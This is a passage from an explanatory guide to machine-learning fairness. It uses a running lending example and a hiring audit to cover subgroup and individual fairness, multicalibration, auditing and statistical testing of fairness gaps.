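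Another simulation gives a reason to distrust accuracy as the measure of success. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that credit scores could fall after a default but never rise. Under this assumption, approving more Black applicants lowered their average creditworthiness, but the lender's accuracy improved because refusal became the correct decision for more of them. The apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers instead measured the lender's profits and losses on its loans.

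## Protecting subgroups and individuals inside the averages

A selection rate or an error rate averages over a whole group, so a lender can keep every gap within its tolerance and still treat part of a group very badly. Suppose half the applicants in each of our lender's groups are women, and the lender reaches demographic parity by approving 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. It could distribute the loans like this:

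| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 300 (17%) | 250 of 300 (83%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Group B | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Both groups | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The selection rate is 50% in both groups and for both sexes, yet no woman in group B gets a loan. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler case. If a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a rule that approves only Black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or white men. This can happen without malice, because a training algorithm with one limit for race and another for sex can meet both limits with such a rule.

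### Treating similar people similarly

One response is to protect each person directly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argues that parity guarantees individuals very little. We saw that a careless lender can reach parity by choosing people in group B at random. A hostile lender could deliberately choose applicants from the group who will default, then cite their defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. The paper also mentions a milder form in hiring, where some firms under audit apparently interviewed enough minority candidates but took less care to find the strongest ones.

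Their alternative is that similar people should receive similar treatment, a principle that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Let d(x, y) measure how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let M(x) be the probability that the lender approves applicant x. For every pair of applicants, the lender must satisfy

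|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The lender minimises its expected loss under this condition by solving a linear program. A solution always exists, because approving everyone with the same probability satisfies every constraint.

Suppose d is the difference between two applicants' calibrated scores. Our lender's original decisions then break the condition. Someone in group A with a score of 0.80 is certain to get a loan, and someone in group B with a score of 0.125 is certain not to, so their probabilities of approval differ by 1 while their scores differ by only 0.675. A fixed cut-off also treats people just above it differently from people just below it, so Dwork and colleagues allow random decisions. If the lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to her score, it would satisfy the condition, with selection rates of 50% in group A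 and 30% in group B.

No rule that satisfies the condition can produce a gap larger than those 20 points here. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average change in scores that would give one group the same distribution of scores as the other. Treating similar people similarly therefore ensures approximate parity only if the two groups already had similar distributions of scores.

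The main difficulty is defining the distance d between individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* suggests that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Credit scores already serve this purpose in lending, but a lender that uses its own score as d gives no protection to people whom the score misjudges. Defining d is hard even in simple cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. An employer would have to put a number on the difference between them, and between every other pair of applicants.

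*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to judge how different the two people are in only a small sample of pairs. No sample can guarantee that a model treats the two people in every pair differently only in proportion to how different they are, so the method aims to meet this condition on average for the members of many subgroups.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a narrower version of individual fairness that compares each person with a hypothetical copy who differs only in the protected attribute. This avoids defining d, but the copy may be impossible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a country where only women can take three months' parental leave. If an employer there denies every woman a bonus, a woman who took the leave can't point to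 a man with the same record who got one, because no such man can exist.

Cooper and Bousdira instead look for a smallest set of features that determines the decision among people who could exist. They call the decision fair if such a set contains no protected feature and no broader explanation makes that set redundant. Their test can also expose a disguised rule. Suppose an adoption agency approves a couple if the child shares a race with both partners, or if the child shares a race with neither but the partners share one with each other. The first part considers only the child's match with each parent, which Cooper and Bousdira assume is legitimate. But the whole rule approves exactly those couples who share a race.

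### Why equal rates conflict with equal treatment

Equalising rates can require a lender to treat people with the same score differently. In the finer scores from the previous section, 40 of group B's refused applicants score 0.45 and 60 score 0.20, while all 300 of group A's refused applicants score 0.20. The lender can approve the 40 consistently by lowering the cut-off to 0.45 for everybody, which narrows the gap in selection rates from 22 points to 12.

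To close the rest of the gap, it must approve 48 of the 60 people in group B who score 0.20, while still refusing the other 12 and all 300 people in group A with that score. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out more generally that if a model's predictions are related to the group, any adjustment that removes the relationship has to depend on the group. They also warn that consistent treatment can carry old inequalities forward if the measure of similarity reflects them.

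Dwork and colleagues considered a lender that must treat similar applicants similarly and also approve two groups at equal rates. If the groups are far apart, only trivial rules meet both requirements, such as giving every applicant the same chance of a loan. They suggest requiring similar treatment within each group and relaxing that requirement between groups. Their method matches members of one group to members of the other, changing people's positions as little as possible, and then treats each person like her matches. This makes it harder for the lender to reach parity by deliberately choosing a group's weakest applicants.

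### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, constructed training penalties that range from group fairness to individual fairness. They compare every person in one group with every person in the other, and give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the weight w is 1 if both people have the same outcome and 0 otherwise. With s for a person's score, the two extreme penalties are

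individual penalty = average over all pairs of w × (s_A − s_B)²

group penalty = [average over all pairs of w × (s_A − s_B)]²

The group and individual penalties differ in when they square the differences in scores. Suppose one applicant in group A scores 0.2 more than her counterpart in group B, and another scores 0.2 less than hers. The group penalty averages the two differences before squaring, so they cancel and the penalty is zero. The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, which gives 0.04. Intermediate penalties let differences cancel only within chosen sets of pairs.

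For our lender's original calibrated scores, the group penalty is 0.004 and the individual penalty is 0.062. Adding 0.128 to every score in group B would eliminate the group penalty but only reduce the individual penalty to 0.053. Most of the individual penalty comes from people with the same outcome but very different scores, such as a creditworthy applicant in group A who scored 0.80 and one in group B who scored 0.125.

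Berk and colleagues tested the penalties on six datasets. They measured how much the squared error rose above that of an unconstrained model as they required each penalty to fall to a smaller fraction of its value in that model. The error rose mildly for Compas and for data on prison sentences, but steadily for law students and for crime in US communities. On Taiwanese credit card data, it rose substantially under the group and intermediate penalties and was much more stable under the individual one, even though the group penalty is never larger than the individual one for any given model. This is possible because each penalty starts from its own value in the unconstrained model. Berk and colleagues found no pattern that held for every dataset.

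These penalties use recorded outcomes instead of an outside measure of similarity, so they inherit any bias in the records. They are also all zero for a model that gives everyone the same score, and the models' scores did become more uniform as the penalty's weight increased.

### Whether the principles conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, denies that individual and group fairness rest on opposing principles. In his example, an employer adjusts a model because it favours men, and a rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that such disputes come from unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. Once people state those assumptions, he argues, there will rarely be cases where both fairness measures apply and conflict.

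A remark by Dwork and colleagues supports him. If unequal access to resources has held back some members of a group, that group's strongest members may be most comparable to the other group's strongest members, even if they have lower scores. If similarity is defined this way, predictions can have equal rates across the groups and still treat similar people similarly.

Binns also questions whether individual fairness is really about individuals. A model makes the same prediction for everyone with the same recorded features, however different their circumstances. Someone who believes each case deserves its own judgement could therefore object even to an individually fair model, since it still treats people as members of a group.

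His argument about principles is convincing, but a lender that doesn't know why its base rates differ still has to choose. If the scores are accurate, each of the 48 people in group B and the 300 people refused in group A has an 80% chance of defaulting, whatever the cause. The lender needs a reason to lend to the 48 and not the 300, and a definition of similarity provides one only if the lender can defend that definition.

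### Limits for every subgroup

A compromise is to keep limits on rates but apply them to many more groups. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose there are five yes-or-no attributes, and a subgroup can be defined by "yes", "no" or either answer on each. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 subgroups, leaving out the one that includes everybody. Many of them contain so few people that their measured rates are mostly noise. If 10% of applicants answered "yes" to each attribute and the attributes were unrelated, 131 of the 242 subgroups would average ten or fewer of our lender's 1,000 applicants, and 51 of those would average one or fewer.

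Nor can the lender demand equal rates for every conceivable set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore start from a structured class of subgroups, such as all combinations of protected attributes, and require for each subgroup that

subgroup's share of applicants × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

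For false positive rates, the formula uses only people whose true outcome is negative. The first factor is the share of all applicants who are in the subgroup and would default.

In the table at the start of this section, women in group B make up 20% of applicants, and their selection rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product of share and gap is 0.10. With γ at 0.01, their rate could differ from the overall rate by at most 5 points. But the same limit would let the lender refuse everyone in a subgroup of 20 people, who make up 2% of applicants, since 0.02 × 0.50 is also 0.01. Weighting by size prevents noise in tiny subgroups from dominating the result, but it gives small minorities very little protection.

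The training method for these limits extends the two-player game in the reductions algorithm. That algorithm keeps a separate penalty weight for every limit, which is impractical with millions of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues instead use an auditor, a program that searches for the subgroup with the worst violation. The learner trains a new classifier with penalties for the subgroups found so far, and the auditor searches again. As before, the result is an average of many classifiers.

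### Why auditing is as hard as learning

In the opening table, guessing that the lender refused women in group B and approved everyone else is right for 700 of the 1,000 applicants, while guessing that it approved everyone is right for only 500. Kearns and colleagues prove that when the lender approves half of all applicants, finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the lender's decisions better than chance.

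Finding such a subgroup is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does better than chance even when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes, so just checking a finished model can be intractable.

The equivalence also means that ordinary learning software can do the auditing, since it often finds good rules on real data even though the problem is hard in the worst case. An audit requires only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the true outcomes, so a regulator could run one without seeing the lender's other data.

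### Experiments with the auditor

The first test used records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes mostly describing race. The model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the limits applied to false positive rates. Kearns and colleagues obtained models ranging from one with 12% error and a worst violation of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no violation that the auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would give 30% error.

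Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, then tested whether ordinary limits on single attributes would be enough to protect subgroups. They trained models with a version of the reductions algorithm that limited each protected attribute separately, and audited them for subgroup violations. On three of four datasets, the violations were much worse than in models trained with the auditor. On the fourth, which covers who passes the US bar exam, limits on four single attributes protected the subgroups almost as well. Having few attributes doesn't explain this exception, because the census income data had only three and still showed a large difference.

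Accuracy fell by different amounts in different datasets. In the communities data, cutting the worst violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the data, that corresponds to reducing a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points. In data on students' course results, the auditor found no remaining violation after a 2% increase in error. Limits on single attributes increased the error there by over 3% and never got the worst violation below 0.002.

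An auditor built from ordinary learning software can miss a violation. To check for this, the researchers restricted the communities data to two protected attributes and measured 400 subgroups directly. At first, 61% of the subgroups had a violation above 0.02, and after about 1,300 rounds none was above 0.0028. That is reassuring for two attributes but provides little evidence about 18. On census incomes, training had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. All of these results come from the records used in training, including one dataset of just 396 students, so they don't establish that the limits would hold for new people.

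### Multicalibration

The lender that gave everybody in group B a score of 0.30 showed that calibration has the same weakness as equal rates. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires calibration in every sufficiently large subgroup that a chosen class of simple rules, such as all combinations of four attributes, can identify. The attributes needn't be protected ones. In each subgroup, the average true probability among people with the same score must be within α of that score, with exceptions for at most a fraction α of the subgroup.

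The training algorithm patches the scores one subgroup at a time.

1. It starts with a set of scores, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. For each subgroup, it sorts the members into narrow bands of scores and compares the average score in each band with the share of people who repaid.
3. If the two differ by more than the allowed error, it shifts the scores in that band by the difference.
4. It repeats the comparisons with the new scores, and stops when none of them fails.

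The starting scores can also come from an existing model. Suppose that among group B's 288 applicants with a score of 0.125, 40 have held the same job for ten years, and 18 of those 40 would repay. The algorithm raises the scores of all 40 to 0.45. Of the 248 people in group B who still have a score of 0.125, 18 would repay, or 7.3%. With α at 5 points, group B now fails the comparison at that score, so a second patch lowers the 248 scores to 0.073.

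The process ends because every patch reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, which can't fall below zero. The first patch reduces it by 0.04 × 0.325², or about 0.004. But each patch changes which people the algorithm compares next, so repeated checks on the same records can start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with techniques from privacy research. They also prove that, in the worst case, multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the same problem that limits the auditor.

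Unlike most constraints in this field, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any comparison set of models, some multicalibrated set of scores has an expected squared error at most 6α above the best model's. This bound is weak, since an α of 0.05 allows an increase of 0.30, which is more than the error from giving everyone a score of 0.5. They provide better evidence by proving that when patching changes a model's scores substantially, the scores become more accurate.

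But multicalibration doesn't equalise any rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, our lender's two patches change no decision, and the gap in selection rates is still 22 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test shouldn't understate the risk for Ashkenazi patients to make error rates match, but it should distinguish between patients within each population. They think the case against equalising error rates may be even stronger when the requirement covers many subgroups. They accept that their method can't correct unfair data or distinguish people with the same recorded features.

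A lender that also wants parity can still benefit from better scores. With the two patches, it would approve the 40 people with a score of 0.45 first, and its accuracy at full parity would be 77.1% instead of 75.0%.

### Exact search over intersecting groups

A lender can check all 242 subgroups defined by five yes-or-no attributes. Twenty attributes define about 3.5 billion, so the lender has to choose between a fast audit that may miss the worst-treated subgroup and an exact search that may take too long.

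*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods for training models and auditing finished ones. These methods express a task as a set of discrete choices with explicit limits, and a solver looks for the best combination. A 2025 tutorial by Justin and colleagues concentrates on training. In training, a solver can treat each approval as a yes-or-no variable and count approvals directly, without a surrogate for the selection rate. It can also search among models with nearly the same accuracy for one that meets extra limits.

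An exact audit can use a technique called branch and bound to avoid checking most subgroups individually. The search starts with broad subgroups and adds one attribute at a time. When the lender approves half of all applicants, no subgroup's selection rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 50 points, so its violation under the formula of Kearns and colleagues is at most half its share of applicants. Once the search has found a violation of 0.10, it can skip any subgroup with fewer than 200 of the 1,000 applicants, and every narrower subgroup inside it. If the search finishes, the largest violation it has found is provably the largest for any subgroup in those records.

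Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common type of problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. But many of the problems they survey are NP-hard, and size remains the main obstacle. They suggest using exact solutions on smaller problems to measure how far a heuristic's results are from the best possible ones. For our lender, that would mean running the fast auditor on a few attributes at a time and comparing the worst subgroup it finds with the true worst one.

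## Testing whether the constraint holds on new people

An exact search can prove which subgroup has the largest violation in a lender's records, but the lender will use its model on people who aren't in those records. Even if the new applicants come from the same population, their gap will differ from the measured one, because the records are a sample and every rate computed from them contains some chance error. Training adds to the problem because it selects a model partly for having a small gap on these records, and that gap is small partly by chance.

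Exact equality is therefore unattainable. Group sizes often make it impossible within a sample, as in the earlier case of two people in one group and three in the other. Woodworth and colleagues add that a model with equal rates on a sample almost certainly has unequal rates in the population. A sample also can't prove that the population gap is zero, since the same data would be about as likely if the gap were a tenth of a percentage point. A test can show at most that the gap is probably within a tolerance.

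### How uncertain the lender's gaps are

Suppose our lender's 1,000 applicants played no part in training the model. If a rate is s_A among n_A people in one group and s_B among n_B people in the other, the standard error of the gap is

√[s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B]

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap. For the true positive rates, the standard error is

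√(0.8 × 0.2/300 + 0.7 × 0.3/120) = 0.048

The measured gap of 10 points therefore has a margin of error of 9.4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.6 to 19.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, where only 120 applicants would repay. Even with unlimited data on group A, the margin would still be 8.2 points.

| | Measured gap | 95% interval | Within a tolerance of 5 points? |
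|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 22 points | 16.1 to 27.9 | No |
| True positive rate | 10 points | 0.6 to 19.4 | Unclear |
| False positive rate | 10 points | 4.3 to 15.7 | Unclear |
| Precision | 5 points | −4.2 to 14.2 | Unclear |

Going by the measured gaps alone, the lender passed predictive parity and failed the other criteria. Of these results, the intervals support only the failure of demographic parity.

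Showing that a model complies can also take more data than a lender has. Even if both groups had a measured true positive rate of exactly 80%, the margin would be 8.5 points, too wide to show that the actual gap is below 5 points. Bringing the margin down to 5 points would take about 2,900 applicants.

Comparing many rules makes it more likely that one will appear to comply by chance. With the same standard error, a rule whose true gap is 10 points has about a 15% chance of showing a gap within 5 points on these records. If a training algorithm compared 20 such rules and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to comply is 96%. Rules trained on the same data usually make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but an algorithm may also compare far more than 20 rules.

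### A test for approximate discrimination

Woodworth and colleagues define approximate non-discrimination for equalized odds using Γ, the larger of the absolute gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. A predictor meets the definition at level α if Γ is at most α. On our lender's sample, both gaps are 10 points, so Γ is 0.10.

The definition uses rates within each group rather than shares of all applicants, which protects small groups. If creditworthy people in group B made up only 0.5% of all applicants, a 5-point limit on shares of all applicants would let the lender refuse every one of them.

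Their test computes Γ on a sample and reports discrimination if it exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a predictor whose population gaps are exactly zero and catches one with a gap of α or more, provided that the number of people in the sample exceeds

16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

Here P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. For our lender that is creditworthy people in group B, at 12%. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is

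16 × 6.46 / (0.0025 × 0.12) ≈ 345,000 people

The bound says nothing about which verdict to expect for a predictor with a gap between zero and 5 points.

A sample of 345,000 is far more than the test needs. The figure is so large because the proof uses inequalities that hold for any rates and allows for errors in all four combinations of group and outcome at once. For our lender's 1,000 applicants, the same inequalities give a margin of 44 points on Γ, compared with the 9.4 points computed above for the true positive rates. If the rates are near 80% and 20%, about 12,000 applicants should be enough for the test, according to the usual normal approximation.

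The bound is more useful for showing what the sample size depends on. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of people needed. If creditworthy people in group B made up 1.2% of applicants instead of 12%, the lender would need ten times as many people, no matter how many it had in the other three cells. A lender planning a test should first count the people in its rarest cell, because recruiting more people for that cell is cheaper than enlarging the whole sample.

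### Why the constraint needs its own data

A flexible model can satisfy a constraint on the training records by fitting their quirks. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a lender only trains under the constraint, the population gap can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the complexity of the models it chooses from. This isn't just a weakness of the proof. They also construct a case where, at least half the time, the trained classifier has a gap of at least

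3 × ln[(number of candidate classifiers − 1)/5] / (4 × records in the rarest cell)

With 120 records in that cell, this is about 8 points for a million candidate classifiers and 12 points for a billion.

Their remedy is the two-step procedure described earlier, which trains under the constraint on half the data and adjusts the decisions on the other half. The adjustment sets only four approval probabilities, so it can fit little noise, and the final gap no longer depends on the model's complexity. The number of records needed to guarantee a given gap then grows in the same way as the number needed to detect one.

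Training under the constraint still matters because it limits how much accuracy is lost in the adjustment. If a model's gaps are at most α, removing them lowers accuracy by at most α. Our lender's gaps were 10 points, and removing them lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

The drawback is that each step gets only half the records. Our lender would have about 60 creditworthy people from group B for the second step, and the margin of error on the gap in true positive rates would widen from 9.4 points to about 13.

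In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) extend the idea to rate constraints in general. They fit the model's parameters on one dataset and set the Lagrange multipliers on another. The method uses only one multiplier per constraint, even though a network may have millions of parameters. In their theoretical versions of the method, the difference between the constraint violation on the second dataset and the violation on new people doesn't depend on the size of the model.

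The experiments tested simpler versions without that guarantee. The baseline used all the training data for both purposes, so both approaches had the same total amount of data. The table covers the proxy-Lagrangian version and gives the error rate on test data, then how far the worst constraint was exceeded. A negative figure means the model met every limit.

| | No constraint | One dataset | Two datasets |
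|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 14.2%, 30.0 points | 17.3%, 2.2 points | 19.9%, −0.8 points |
| Matching business records | 15.6%, 27.8 points | 22.2%, 7.3 points | 22.1%, 7.2 points |
| Census incomes | 15.6%, 7.5 points | 15.6%, 1.1 points | 16.9%, 0.5 points |
| Compas | 35.3%, 4.6 points | 35.3%, 3.8 points | 37.8%, 0.4 points |

On Compas, the model trained on one dataset was within its limits by half a point on its training data, but on test data it did little better at meeting them than a model with no constraint. The network was deliberately larger than the task required, so that it would overfit. Using separate datasets nearly eliminated the violation but added 2.5 points of error. Separate datasets didn't help with business records, where neither version met all the limits even on its own training data.

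A lender that repeatedly tunes its multipliers on the second dataset will eventually overfit to it too, so the final test needs a third set of records that the lender hasn't used for training or tuning.

Later experiments suggest that gaps in error rates between groups generalise worse than accuracy. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on face photographs and found that violations of equalized odds differed between training and test data by more than ten times as much as classification error did. Their method keeps the decision boundary further from the rarer groups, whose few training examples represent new members poorly.

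Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared ordinary training on Compas with three penalties meant to reduce the gap between men and women. All four had a larger gap on new people than in training, especially with few records, and some penalties doubled the difference. In their bound for demographic parity, the difference depends on how much the model reflects individual records, multiplied by

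1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

For our lender, this is only slightly larger than it would be for two groups of 500. With groups of 950 and 50, it would be about five times as large. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) also concludes that a measured gap holds for new people only if the model's adaptation to its data was limited and no group is extremely small.

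### Groups too small to judge

Dividing people into subgroups makes the rarest cell even rarer. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a fixed tolerance treats a gap among 10 people like a gap among 10,000. They instead test whether chance could explain the difference between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's. Their test uses an interval like the one above if the subgroup and everyone else each include at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise, they first treat all possible rates as equally likely, update this with the observed counts, draw many plausible gaps from the resulting distribution and take the middle 95%.

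They also work out when a subgroup is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If the model refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the test detects one. If the model refuses 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused.

The weakness of their test is that it replaces the tolerance with statistical significance. A lender with a million applicants could fail over a gap of 0.3 points, while one with 30 could pass with a gap of 20 points. Comparing the whole interval with a tolerance avoids both problems, but the result will often be inconclusive. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. A lender that checked 242 subgroups at the 5% level would expect about 12 false alarms even if it treated every subgroup alike.

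### When nobody recorded the group

Many lenders have no record of race, so auditors in the United States often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's neighbourhood. According to *STRATA* (2025), which presents another way to infer race from names and places, BISG misclassifies about 15% of Florida voters.

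Suppose a proxy puts 15% of our lender's applicants in the wrong group, and its mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The people it labels as group A then consist of 510 from A and 60 from B, and their selection rate is 47.7%. The rate for those it labels as group B is 32.6%. The measured gap is 15 percentage points instead of 22 because each labelled group contains people from both groups.

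The measured gap can also grow if the proxy's mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose its only mistake is to place 60 of group B's approved applicants in group A, perhaps because they live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to A. The measured gap would then be 39 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites evidence from real loan data of bias in both directions.

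Another common method estimates each applicant's probability of belonging to each group and counts her towards each in proportion to that probability. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that this method produced an approval gap of 1.4 points in small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019, compared with 2.3 points when race was estimated from images. Because the image-based figure is also an estimate, the comparison is better evidence of how much the choice of proxy matters than of the true gap.

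Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, pair this weighted estimate with a second one, the slope of a straight line fitted to decisions against each person's estimated probability of belonging to group A. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, actual members of group A get more approvals.
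- Within each actual group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to A get more approvals.

With our proxy that errs at random, the weighted estimate is 10.6 points and the slope is 22 points, which equals the true gap. If the second condition held strictly, the slope would be too high and the true gap would lie between the two estimates. If the two relationships ran in opposite directions, the estimates would no longer bracket the true gap. Checking the conditions requires a small sample of people whose group is known. On voter records, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than the ranges from earlier methods.

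Applicants could also supply their group in a protected form. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020), a random step sometimes changes a person's answer, so the lender never knows anyone's group for certain. If the step leaves 85% of answers unchanged, our lender again measures a gap of 15 points. If the lender applied its 5-point tolerance to these answers, it would allow a true gap of about 7 points.

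But here the lender knows the error rate exactly and can undo it. Of its 412 approved applicants, about 272 would be recorded as group A. If x of them really belong to A, then

0.85x + 0.15 × (412 − x) = 271.8

which gives x = 300, the correct number. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants gives 600 people in A.

The correction needs more data. In Mozannar and colleagues' bound for equalized odds, keeping 85% of answers roughly doubles the number of people required, and keeping 60% multiplies it by 81. Where the law allows a lender to ask, the scheme still seems better than guessing from surnames, because nobody has to assume how the errors relate to the decisions.

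### Changes after deployment

Even a careful test describes only the population the lender sampled, which may change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in the groups' base rates. They assume that, within each group, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features as before, so each group's true and false positive rates don't change.

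Suppose a recession lowers group B's base rate from 30% to 20% and leaves group A alone.

| Group B | Before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 10 points | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Selection rate | 28% | 22% | 22 points | 28 points |
| Precision | 75% | 63.6% | 5 points | 16.4 points |

A lender that met equalized odds would still meet it, but one that met demographic parity or predictive parity might not. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the base rates move in a particular proportion. With our lender's rates, the base rates would have to move by the same number of points in both groups.

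The lender can detect this change before anyone has had time to repay. Group B's selection rate is

base rate × 0.70 + (1 − base rate) × 0.10

so a selection rate of 22% implies a base rate of 20%. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses estimates of this kind to correct the scores and choose new cut-offs for each group. The weak point is the assumption about features. In a recession, people with good credit histories may lose their jobs and default, and then the old error rates no longer apply.

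The makeup of the applicant pool can change too. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that many existing methods either handle only one kind of change or need information about the new population during training. It proposes training a classifier to be stable as group proportions vary.

A more basic difficulty is that the lender sees repayment only for people it approved. It can check selection rates and precision, but not true positive rates, which depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid. In group B, anywhere from none to all of the 288 refused applicants could have repaid, so the true positive rate is between 23% and 100%. In group A it is between 44% and 100%. Without further assumptions, the gap between the two rates could be anything from 77 points in A's favour to 56 in B's.

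The lender could approve a random tenth of refused applicants to estimate what share of them are creditworthy. About 49 of the 59 extra loans would go unpaid. With only roughly 29 of the loans going to group B, the lender could estimate the share for that group only to within about 12 percentage points, and group B's true positive rate could still be anywhere from 54% to 98%. A useful experiment would have to be larger, and the lender would need to decide whether the information justifies making loans that harm the people who can't repay them.

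People may also change the model's decisions. If loan officers rejected one in ten of the group B applicants the model had approved, and none of those it had approved in group A, the gap in selection rates would grow from 22 points to about 25. A test of the model's output would miss this, so the lender has to test final decisions as well.

### An audit of deployed hiring tools

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit's result can depend on which decisions the auditor groups together. The study uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics had no power under the contract to edit or veto the research.

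For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. It recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5, on average 58% of them. The company says it works to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had earlier examined seven models and found that the company had trained them under a constraint to avoid adverse impact.

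Bommasani and colleagues counted a group as facing adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. When they first pooled all applications, the selection rates were 58.3% for white, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest, so every group passed the four-fifths rule.

They then ran a separate test for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests.

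| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| The same, without the correction | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

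US guidelines are better read as requiring a test for each position, because they treat each job separately. A high selection rate for Black applicants to warehouse jobs does not help a Black applicant rejected for a finance job. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's official example for its audit law appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which would hide a low selection rate in one job behind a high rate in another.

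The results probably underestimate the problem. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four groups, which left many positions with too few people to test. Tests on positions with few applicants also have little power to detect a problem. For example, if a model recommended 12 of 20 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants would be half as high, but the difference would not be statistically significant.

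The study doesn't show why models built to avoid adverse impact still had it. One possible explanation is that pymetrics trained its models on data from employees and people in its database, who may differ from the applicants for a given job. The seven models examined earlier may also have been unrepresentative.

The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they couldn't compare true positive rates or say whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. They also couldn't see whom employers hired. Some clients divided the scores into three or five levels, and earlier research is mixed on whether people who follow such recommendations discriminate more or less. The audit therefore measures recommendations rather than hiring decisions, but positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, so an applicant without a recommendation had little chance.

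### What a test report should state

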